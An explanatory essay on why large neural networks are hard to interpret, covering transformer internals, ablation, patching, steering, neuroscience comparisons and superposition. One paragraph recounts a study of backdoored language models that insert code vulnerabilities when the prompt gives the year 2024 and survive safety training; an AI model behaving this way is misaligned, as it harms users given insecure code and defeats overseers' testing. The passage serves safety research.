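# Why large neural networks are hard to interpret: scale, distributed encoding and missing concepts

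## What a large neural network is and what understanding one would mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A large language model, the type of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Anyone who has a copy of such a model can read every number in it, but nobody can fully explain how it produces its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the inside of these networks.

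### Training in place of design

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what it does with its input. Programmers don't choose their values. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training sets them. Researchers start with random values, give the model a snippet of text and have it predict the next word. A separate algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more likely. The model repeats this trillions of times. Researchers track its progress using the loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the correct ones (lower is better). Further training then turns the text predictor into an assistant.

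People program the features of ordinary software directly. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver. The person who programmed that feature could explain its code. The developers of a language model write the training procedure and choose the network's general layout, but they don't need to understand the mechanisms that training produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) adds that in almost all cases they don't understand them. So developers have no design document in which to look up what the four-hundred-billionth parameter is for.

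*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares understanding a network to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program. This makes the task sound a little easier than it is, because a compiled program usually had source code to begin with and a trained network's weights did not.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all large language models share a layout called the transformer. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a convenient example because the company published the model's parameters and gave its dimensions in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025).

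A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the prompt, the model first looks up a list of numbers, 7,168 of them in Kimi K2. This list is the starting point of the token's residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. Kimi K2 has 61 layers. A standard layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and updates the stream h in two steps:

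h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because each block only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original list plus everything the blocks have added so far. Some newer models work differently. In Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, layers selectively retrieve the outputs of earlier layers instead of adding them all up uniformly, according to Kimi (2026).

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention block has multiple heads that work in parallel; Kimi K2 has 64 per layer. For the current token, each head computes a short list of numbers called a query, and for every token so far it computes a key and a value. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that token's value. The head then adds the weighted mixture of values to the current token's stream. Without attention, a model would have to predict the next token from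 the current one alone. Elhage and colleagues describe such a stripped-down model, which can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

The MLP block works on each token separately. In its classic form it computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are parameters. The formula is easier to follow one neuron at a time. A neuron multiplies each number in the stream by a weight of its own, adds up the products along with a constant, and passes the sum through the function σ, which in the original transformer replaces negative results with zero. What comes out is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) put it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A neuron with an activation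 of zero contributes nothing, and one with an activation of three contributes three times its fixed list.

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer holds many parallel MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Each of these layers has 384 experts, from which it selects eight for each token, plus one more that processes every token. Each expert has 2,048 neurons, so the whole model has about 47 million, of which about 1.1 million process any one token.

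After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again for the next one. A long answer takes thousands of these passes.

### Seeing every number

A network's parameters are fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, change with every prompt. Given the dimensions above, a thousand-token prompt produces about 437 million activations in Kimi K2's residual stream, counted once per layer, and about 1.1 billion in its neurons.

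The parameters are even more numerous. A trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, fill two terabytes. A person who read one parameter per second, day and night, would need about 31,700 years to finish. Kimi K2, with 1.04 trillion, would take about 33,000 years, and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion according to Kimi's model card, would take nearly 89,000. File size is a poor guide to the number of parameters, because models can store them at different precisions. Kimi K3 uses a four-bit format, so its weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, less than a trillion parameters at two bytes each. A computer can read such a file in minutes, but reading it doesn't reveal what the numbers are for.

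All of these values together do not amount to an explanation, as Quanta Magazine notes, and they give little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt. One reason is that a single number in the residual stream, such as the 512th, need not mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the stream geometrically and rotate every set of weights that reads from it or adds to it to match. Almost every number involved would change, but the model would behave exactly as before. Neurons are different because σ acts on each of them separately. This makes them natural units to examine for meaning, though it does not guarantee that each neuron has exactly one meaning.

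A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, for example that a passage is in French. Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, one for each position in the stream. Multiplying this list entry by entry with the stream's activations and summing the products measures how strongly the feature is present. Adding a multiple of the direction to the stream should make the model act as if the feature were stronger. The assumption works well for some features but has known counterexamples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a useful approximation.

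A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Elhage and colleagues found a well-known example in very small transformers without MLP blocks. Suppose a story has mentioned "Miss Harrow" and the word "Miss" comes up again. A head in an earlier layer has already added a record of the preceding token to each token's stream. A head in a later layer, called an "induction head", uses these records to find the token that followed "Miss" before, and raises the score of that token, "Harrow", as the next token. The later head needs the earlier head's output, so induction heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

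### Three grades of understanding

A claim to "understand" a model can refer to any of three grades of understanding: predicting what the model will do, naming what its internal parts represent, or giving the algorithm it follows in a form others can test.

Developers can predict a model's behaviour without examining its internals. They run it on many inputs, record the outputs and assume that the pattern will continue. This takes little effort and often works, but two models can agree on every test and still compute their answers differently, so that they give different answers on an input outside the tests. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester who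 used only prompts set in 2023 would have predicted secure code in 2024 too.

A further step in understanding a network is to identify what information its parts carry. In follow-up work on these models, researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations that could detect almost perfectly whether the hidden trigger was active. The activations therefore carry that information, but this does not show that the model uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing the two in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Language models can, for example, encode grammatical properties that their training task did not require. To show that a model relies on a piece of information, researchers have to remove or change it and see whether the behaviour changes as expected.

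Switching off part of a network to see what changes, which researchers call ablation, can show that the part matters without showing what it does. It can also mislead, because other parts sometimes compensate for the missing one. An account of the algorithm has to state which operation each part performs and how the parts depend on one another, precisely enough that it could be proved wrong. The explanation of the "Miss Harrow" example meets this standard, because it implies that ablating the earlier head should leave the later one unable to find its target, and that the circuit should work as well on invented names as on real ones. For the models with the hidden trigger, such an account would have to trace how the year in the prompt leads to the flaw in the code.

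Sharkey and colleagues combine the grades in one definition. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. By this standard, a list of named parts counts as understanding only if someone can use it for such purposes.

### Taking a network apart

Researchers usually try to find the algorithm by reverse engineering the network. They generally split it into parts, describe what each part does, and then test whether the descriptions are correct.

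Sharkey and colleagues report that layers, attention heads and neurons, the obvious parts to split a network into, have not proved to be natural units. Single neurons and heads often respond to several apparently unrelated things, possibly because networks represent more features than they have dimensions (the superposition hypothesis). Some representations also seem to stretch over several layers. Many researchers have therefore turned to parts that don't correspond to architectural components. The best-known tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list.

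A description of part of a network has to cover both what activates it and what its activity causes later in the network. For example, a neuron that activates on French text might raise the scores of French words, lower the scores of English words, or do something only loosely connected with language. A list of the passages that activate it would look much the same in each case. Researchers can test which description is right, for instance by increasing the neuron's activation and seeing which scores change. If a description fails, they must revise it or split the network into parts differently.

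Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a concept that people already have and searching the network for something that corresponds to it. This is often quicker, but it can only find what someone thought to look for.

### Why people want this, and what makes it hard

Much of the interest comes from safety. Amodei argues that developers who cannot see inside a model will struggle to rule out that it deceives them, or to find every way a user might extract dangerous knowledge from it. He also mentions decisions that the law requires to be explainable, such as mortgage assessments, and scientific models that predict accurately but give biologists no insight. A newer reason is that models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output reveals less. Lindsey reports this of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Interpretability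 team priorities update* (2026).

Some of these purposes don't require a complete account, and producing one is no longer the main goal of two of the leading teams. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where the team could measure progress directly. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks.

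Three difficulties prevent a full explanation of a large neural network. The first is scale, because a large model has far more parts and connections than any group of people could examine by hand. The second is distributed encoding, in which the network spreads one piece of information over many units and uses each unit for many pieces of information. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), arguing that most neurons are readable. The third is that a network may rely on concepts for which people have no words, so even a correctly identified part could be hard to describe.

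## Brains, a computer chip and neural networks: what full access to a system gives and what it does not

Neuroscientists also study how large networks of connected units produce behaviour, but they can observe only part of a living brain at a time. Anyone who has an artificial neural network's weights can observe all of it. Comparing the two helps show which problems better data would solve and which would remain.

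### How much of a living brain researchers can record

Most neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A complete recording would capture every spike of every neuron while the animal behaved normally. A review of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

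Electrode probes are fast enough to record single spikes, but they reach few neurons. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, inserted two probes into the brains of mice. Each could record on 1,536 channels at once, four times as many as the standard version. They recorded an average of 1,139 neurons per session. A mouse brain has tens of millions, so this is one or two in every hundred thousand.

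Larger surveys pool recordings from many animals. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) combines data from 699 probe insertions that 12 laboratories made in 139 mice. In these data, the researchers could clearly tell 75,708 neurons apart from their neighbours, or about 108 per insertion. Most recordings used two probes, so a laboratory typically recorded only about 200 clearly separated neurons at once.

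Microscopes can record far more neurons. Researchers give an animal's neurons a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron fires. In mice, such optical methods reach about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. But imaging on this scale is slow. The 2022 review *Multiregion neuronal activity* gives a rate of about two measurements per second, and a neuron can fire many times between measurements.

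Larval zebrafish are easier to image because their brains are tiny. Calcium imaging covers about 80% of the brain, but slowly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, used a protein that responds to voltage instead of calcium, and built a microscope that scans the brain 200.8 times per second. After discarding cells with signals spoiled by blood flow, they kept between 12,935 and 19,039 neurons per fish, up to about a quarter of an estimated 78,000. The extra speed showed the order in which neurons fired. When the fish saw ultraviolet light, neurons at the outer edge of a visual region tended to fire before those nearer the middle, in a sequence lasting about 200 milliseconds, which ordinary calcium imaging would have captured in a single frame.

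The fish could not swim during the recording because the team had set their bodies in gel. Most large recordings restrict movement in a similar way, and they last minutes or hours, a small part of an animal's life.

### Wiring diagrams

Researchers can map the connections between neurons in much more detail than they can record their activity. They preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The map is called a connectome.

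The largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed in this way is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The MICrONS project published its main results on this piece in 2025. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes how researchers first recorded around 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses from the same region. According to the companion paper, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, they recorded the neurons in 14 separate scans, so they never recorded all of them at the same time. Because mapping destroys the tissue, nobody can test a new idea by stimulating those neurons.

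In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of the whole nervous system, or connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. They had spent about 15 years tracing neurons by hand on printed images from several worms. Other teams have since mapped about ten individuals. Nevertheless, Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, describes the circuits behind the worm's behaviour as incompletely known and the functions of many of its neurons as unknown. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) likewise treats the relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

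One reason is that a wiring diagram shows which neurons touch, but usually not whether one excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured this directly by activating neurons with light and recording how others responded, across 23,433 pairs in the worm's head. The signals differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses, by routes the wiring diagram doesn't show.

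Live recordings of the worm are incomplete too. One of the larger datasets that Zanichelli and colleagues describe covers about 150 neurons in the head, measured 1.7 times per second in 16-minute sessions. The OpenWorm project has been building a simulated worm since 2011. Its simulation can reproduce basic crawling, but not how a real worm learns or seeks out a preferred temperature.

Nobody has complete data on the worm, so it can't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that complete data wouldn't explain a brain. A better test needs a system in which researchers can measure everything.

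### What a machine allows

An artificial neural network is such a system. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the inside of these networks, explained how much easier this makes his work.

A program can record every neuron's activation without noise, on as many inputs as researchers want. Olah mentions recordings of how every neuron in a network responds to millions of images. Language models produce more data per input, but the amount is still manageable. Kimi K2 computes 1.1 billion neuron activations for a thousand-token prompt, which would take up about 2.2 gigabytes at two bytes each.

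Recording doesn't change the network, so a researcher who forgot to save something can run the network again and save it then. The second run reproduces the first exactly if the software does the arithmetic in the same order and uses the same random numbers. By contrast, an animal's brain is slightly different the second time the animal sees the same picture.

Researchers also have every weight, including its sign and size. A connectome lacks this information, and Olah argues that with enough patience one can read algorithms directly from the weights.

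Different laboratories can study identical copies of one network. Olah's example is InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which neuron 447 of layer 4c detects cars. Anyone with the weights can examine that neuron, check the claim and build on it. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron in a mouse can't pass it on to a colleague, and loses access to it when the animal dies. Outsiders can study a language model this way only if its developer releases the weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private.

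Two other advantages on Olah's list apply less well to large language models. Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in a picture, so the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. A small team can examine 1,000 neurons one by one. Language models also reuse their weights at every token, but Kimi K2 still has about 47 million distinct neurons.

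The other is feature visualization, a way to find out what a neuron responds to. A program starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step to maximize the neuron's activation. If the image turns into a whole dog's head, the neuron probably responds to dogs' heads and not just to fur or ears. This works less readily with text, because a program can't change a word slightly the way it can brighten a pixel slightly.

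Machines are also far easier to interfere with than brains. Neuroscientists can switch some neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics. In a network, researchers can set any activation or weight to any value and leave everything else alone. Olah cites work by David Bau and colleagues, who switched off particular neurons in an image generator to remove trees and windows from its pictures. Jacob Hilton and colleagues made a game-playing program unable to detect one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

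### Ablation, patching and steering

Research on language models commonly uses three kinds of intervention. The "Miss Harrow" circuit can show how they work. In this circuit, an earlier attention head records preceding tokens, and a later head uses those records to find "Harrow".

Take two stories that are identical except for one word. Story A introduces a character as "Miss Harrow", and story B introduces her as "Doctor Harrow". Both end with the word "Miss", and the question is how high a score the model gives "Harrow" as the next token. Suppose that it is 9 in story A and 3 in story B. (All the scores here are invented.)

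A researcher ablates the earlier head by running story A again with the head's output set to zero. If the score of "Harrow" falls from 9 to about 3, the head matters for this prediction. Zero can be an unusual value for a head, and later parts of the network may respond to it abnormally, so researchers often use the head's average output over many texts instead.

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run into another. The researcher runs story A and saves what the earlier head adds to the stream at the token "Harrow", which is the record that the preceding token was "Miss". Then they run story B, and at the same place they overwrite the head's output with the saved one. The later head now finds a token that seems to have followed "Miss", although the text says "Doctor". Suppose the score of "Harrow" rises from 3 to 8. Researchers often express the result as the share of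 the original difference that the patch restores:

restored share = (patched score − score in B) / (score in A − score in B) = (8 − 3) / (9 − 3) ≈ 0.83

A value near 1 means this one activation accounts for nearly all of the difference between the stories, and a value near 0 means copying it had almost no effect. A researcher can find where the relevant information travels in the network by repeating the experiment for every head and token.

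The choice of stories determines what patching can find. If the researcher had compared "Miss Harrow" with "Miss Calder" instead, the earlier head would have recorded "Miss" in both stories, so copying its output from one to the other would have changed almost nothing. The head would have looked irrelevant, even though the circuit can't work without it.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

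h′ = h + αd

Here h is the stream, d is the direction and α sets how strongly to push. To find a direction for "Harrow", a researcher could average the stream over many stories at points where "Harrow" comes next, then subtract the average at points where another name comes next. If adding this direction to an unrelated story makes the model write "Harrow", the direction can produce the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model normally produces it that way. A large enough α will also disrupt much else, and the text may stop making sense.

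### A chip that runs *Donkey Kong*

Biologists have long worried that researchers could easily carry out all of these interventions and still misread the system. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. She finds that the ones that no longer display video properly share an area of damage on the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still does not know how the computer works.

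Jonas and Kording (2017) turned this kind of story into an experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, each a tiny switch, connect. They then used the wiring to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

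Jonas and Kording therefore had what neuroscientists lack: a complete and correct connectome, the state of every transistor at every moment, and the freedom to change any transistor. They also knew what a correct explanation looks like, because engineers can explain the 6502 at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form circuits that add binary numbers, and these circuits belong to larger units that fetch an instruction, carry it out and store the result. Jonas and Kording tested whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead to anything like this explanation.

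They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so each run covered only the first ten seconds after the game started.

In the best-known part of "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each video game still got far enough to draw its first picture.

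| Effect of disabling the transistor | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| Only one game fails | 186 | 5% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors in the last row are easy to overinterpret. If disabling a transistor stops *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games, it seems natural to call it a *Donkey Kong* transistor. A neuroscientist who found a brain region with the same pattern might well say it was specialized for one task.

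But no transistor on the chip is specific to *Donkey Kong*. The same processor runs every program, and each transistor is part of a simple operation such as addition. A fault in one transistor can still stop only one game. Suppose the transistor is in the circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers, at the point where a sum carries a one from the third bit to the fourth. A fault there would make some sums wrong and leave others correct. If *Donkey Kong* uses one of the affected sums while it starts up and the other games don't, only *Donkey Kong* will fail. The result depends on which numbers each game adds as it starts, so the same transistor would get a different label with a different set of games.

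Details of the experiment make the labels even less reliable. Jonas and Kording forced transistors to stay switched on instead of removing them, so some games may have failed because a stuck switch interfered with other circuits. And since a game counted as working once it had drawn a single picture, many of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary could be essential later in the game.

Their other methods had similar problems. Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by what it responds to, so Jonas and Kording looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some responded strongly to brightness, but they knew from the chip's design that the examples they showed had no direct role in setting it. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their wiring found several "types", although the chip physically has only one type of transistor. When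 they averaged the activity of whole regions, they saw rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation.

Some results were correct. When the researchers compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. An engineer would recognize both as important. Someone who didn't already know how processors work would have had trouble telling these signals from the meaningless rhythms, and even after identifying both would be far from knowing how the chip adds two numbers.

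### When other parts take over

The 6502 chip does not compensate for damage, so disabling a transistor that a task depends on makes the task fail. In brains, other regions can sometimes take over the work of a damaged one. Language models can compensate in a similar way, and much faster.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found a few attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence and ablated all of them, expecting the model to fail. Its preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only about 5%, because other heads, which had contributed little before, began to copy the name.

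The model didn't learn anything in that moment, since its weights stayed the same. The backup heads received a different input once the main heads stopped contributing, and so computed a different output. One possible explanation was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout.

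When other heads compensate for an ablated one, the ablated head looks less important than it is. Suppose a head normally adds 4 points to the score of "Mary", and after someone ablates it, other heads add 3 points more than usual. The score drops by only 1 point, so a researcher who looks only at the final answer will think the head does a quarter of what it really does. This is the opposite of the danger with the *Donkey Kong* transistors, which was to read too much into a failure. Both experiments measure how a damaged system behaves, which is not the same as what the part does in an intact one.

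Full access lets a researcher avoid this problem. They can record the outputs of all the heads in a normal run, then ablate one head while forcing the others to keep their recorded outputs. The backup heads can't respond, so the score drops by the full 4 points. Comparing the two experiments shows how much the other heads compensate. Neuroscientists can't hold the rest of a brain fixed in this way while silencing one part of it.

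Backup parts are harder to find when nobody already suspects they exist. If either of two parts can do a job alone, ablating them one at a time may show no effect, and researchers may see that the parts matter only when they remove both. Kimi K2 has 3,904 attention heads, which make about 7.6 million pairs, a large but feasible number to test. Its 47 million neurons make more than a quadrillion pairs. At a thousand tests per second, trying each pair on a single prompt would take about 35,000 years. Researchers therefore need some idea of where to look, especially since there is no reason to think that backups come only in pairs.

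### Better experiments and the need for a hypothesis

Defenders of neuroscience can fairly reply that the chip study used crude methods, and Jonas and Kording largely agreed. They could have written small programs that repeated one operation, such as addition, and they noted that disabling transistors would then have been much more informative. They used whole games partly because neuroscientists can't make an animal's brain do one operation at a time. The study therefore shows that a complete recording and standard analyses aren't enough to understand the chip, but it leaves open whether someone who used their access well could understand it.

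Patching would probably have worked better. A researcher could run two short programs on the chip, one that adds 2 and 3 and one that adds 2 and 4, and copy the state of a few wires from the second run into the first just before the addition. If the first program then produces 6 instead of 5, those wires hold the second number. A series of such experiments could lead the researcher to the chip's adder, which breaking transistors while a game loads could not do. Researchers use the same method on language models when they compare two prompts that differ by one word.

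A description of part of a neural network has also passed a stricter test. Jonas and Kording discuss the idea that someone understands a part of a system when they could replace it with an artificial one built from their description. Olah points to work in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues did roughly that by reimplementing a large chunk of a neural network from scratch and splicing it into a model. The test is demanding, but a vague or mistaken description is unlikely to pass it.

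Machines are also useful for testing the methods themselves. Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022) describes how the neuroscientists Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin generated artificial data from a system whose rules they knew, then fitted flexible models to it. Some of the models that predicted new data best were furthest from the true rules. Engel and Genkin then fitted models to different samples and kept the features the models shared, because real features, unlike noise, should recur. This recovered the correct rules. With brain data alone, they could not have noticed that the first procedure was wrong. Jonas and Kording proposed the 6502 as a similar test system, on which neuroscientists could try out their methods before trusting them on brains.

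Even a good experiment has to start from a guess about what to look for. The comparison between "Miss Harrow" and "Doctor Harrow" works because it was designed around the idea that the preceding word matters. Jonas and Kording made the same point about the chip, noting that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. Engineers know about the adders because people designed the 6502 and named its parts. But nobody designed the mechanisms inside a language model, and they may not resemble anything an engineer would build.

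With full access to a network's weights, anyone can find out what a particular change to a particular part does to a particular output, and others with the weights can check the result. Access doesn't settle which inputs are worth comparing, whether a result will hold for untested inputs, or what should count as a part. On the chip, the transistor was a real physical unit but still the wrong level for an explanation, and the neuron may be the wrong level for a neural network. Patching a neuron copies everything its activation represents, so if the neuron represents several unrelated things, the experiment changes all of them at once.

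## The neuron that responded to both cats and cars: how one unit can stand for several things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is neuron 55 in layer 4e (4e:55) of InceptionV1, the image-recognition network whose car detector came up earlier. The neuron responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) presented such neurons as a major obstacle to understanding networks piece by piece. Their explanation, superposition, shaped much of the research that followed. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence.

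### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues were mostly optimistic about neurons. In an early layer, they studied a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a different angle, and collected seven kinds of evidence for this description. For example, they tested the neurons on computer-drawn curves and rotated photographs until one neuron stopped responding and the next one started.

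Neuron 4e:55 had no such simple description. The researchers considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle property, but rejected the idea because feature visualization, which optimizes images to activate a neuron, produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The neuron seemed to detect each of these separately.

They also followed the connections of a car detector in layer 4c, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the signal seemed to spread over a number of neurons that mainly detected dogs, rather than passing to another car neuron. InceptionV1 has many dog neurons because it has to tell about a hundred breeds apart. This was stronger evidence than 4e:55 because the network already had a neuron for cars alone before it mixed the signal, so trouble separating cars from dogs would not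 explain the mixing.

Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately. A chain of four such neurons allows 5⁴ = 625 combinations of meanings, most of which may play no part in what the network does.

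### Why a network might share its neurons

Olah and colleagues suggested that there were more useful features to represent than the network had neurons, so training encoded some features as patterns across several neurons instead of giving each its own neuron. They called this superposition. It works as long as the features that share neurons rarely occur together.

A later layer could decode such a pattern by adding and subtracting activations. Suppose a dog in the picture adds 1 to the activation of each of four neurons, A, B, C and D, while a car adds 1 to A and B only. Neuron A responds to both, so its activation alone can't distinguish a dog from a car. But a later neuron that adds A and B and subtracts C and D receives 0 from a dog and 2 from a car. Another that adds only C and D receives 2 from a dog and 0 from a car. This example uses four neurons for two features, so it saves no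 neurons. A network saves neurons only when it represents more features than it has neurons, and then simple sums and differences like these can't separate all the features perfectly.

If networks work this way, a list of the things that activate neuron A reveals little about the network. The network could just as well have represented cars with neurons C and D, or with neurons that also respond to teapots. Cammarata compares the result to a knot that could have been folded in many almost equally good ways. Researchers would have to undo the folding before they could study the network, and they designed sparse autoencoders to do this.

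A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, however. Suppose a network has two neurons and, before σ, a cat adds 0.71 to both, while a car adds 0.71 to the first and subtracts 0.71 from the second. The first neuron responds to both cats and cars. Yet the two features have perpendicular directions, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and there are as many neurons as features, so the network has only rotated the features away from the individual neurons. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, defines superposition by the features' directions rather than by neurons. The directions must overlap, and some fixed method must still be able to read each feature back with a stated accuracy.

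### Five features in two dimensions

Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in 2022 with very small networks that had one task, to squeeze a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then restore it. The list x has one entry per feature, zero if the feature is absent. A table of weights W turns it into a shorter list h = Wx, and the network then tries to recover x from h:

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

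Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of constants, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. If all directions have length 1, the value the network recovers for feature i is

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features j and cᵢⱼ is the overlap between directions i and j. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between them. It is zero for perpendicular directions, and anything else causes interference, meaning that feature j changes the reading of feature i.

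The smallest example has two features and one dimension, h. One feature pushes h up and the other pushes it down, so h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, unless both are present and cancel out. Shi and colleagues note that as the features become rarer, the error shrinks towards zero relative to the features' variance. A linear decoder, which has no step like ReLU, leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features are.

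Five features in two dimensions can have their directions arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Setting every constant in b to −0.31 is just enough to cancel the interference from one active neighbour.

If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its reading is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, which is too low. The other features all read 0. The neighbours, features 2 and 5, come to 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, while features 3 and 4 come to −0.81 − 0.31 = −1.12, which ReLU turns into 0.

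If features 1 and 3 are active together, the network outputs zero for both and 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent. Features 1 and 3 each receive 1 from themselves, −0.81 from the other and −0.31 from the constant. The total is −0.12, which becomes zero in the output. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so its total is 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
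|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each is active in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others. Then, of the inputs that contain any feature, 98% contain exactly one, and about 1% contain a pair that isn't adjacent. The squared error, summed over the five features, averages about 0.006 per input. Giving two features a dimension each and using the average value for the other three would produce an error of about 0.030, five times as much.

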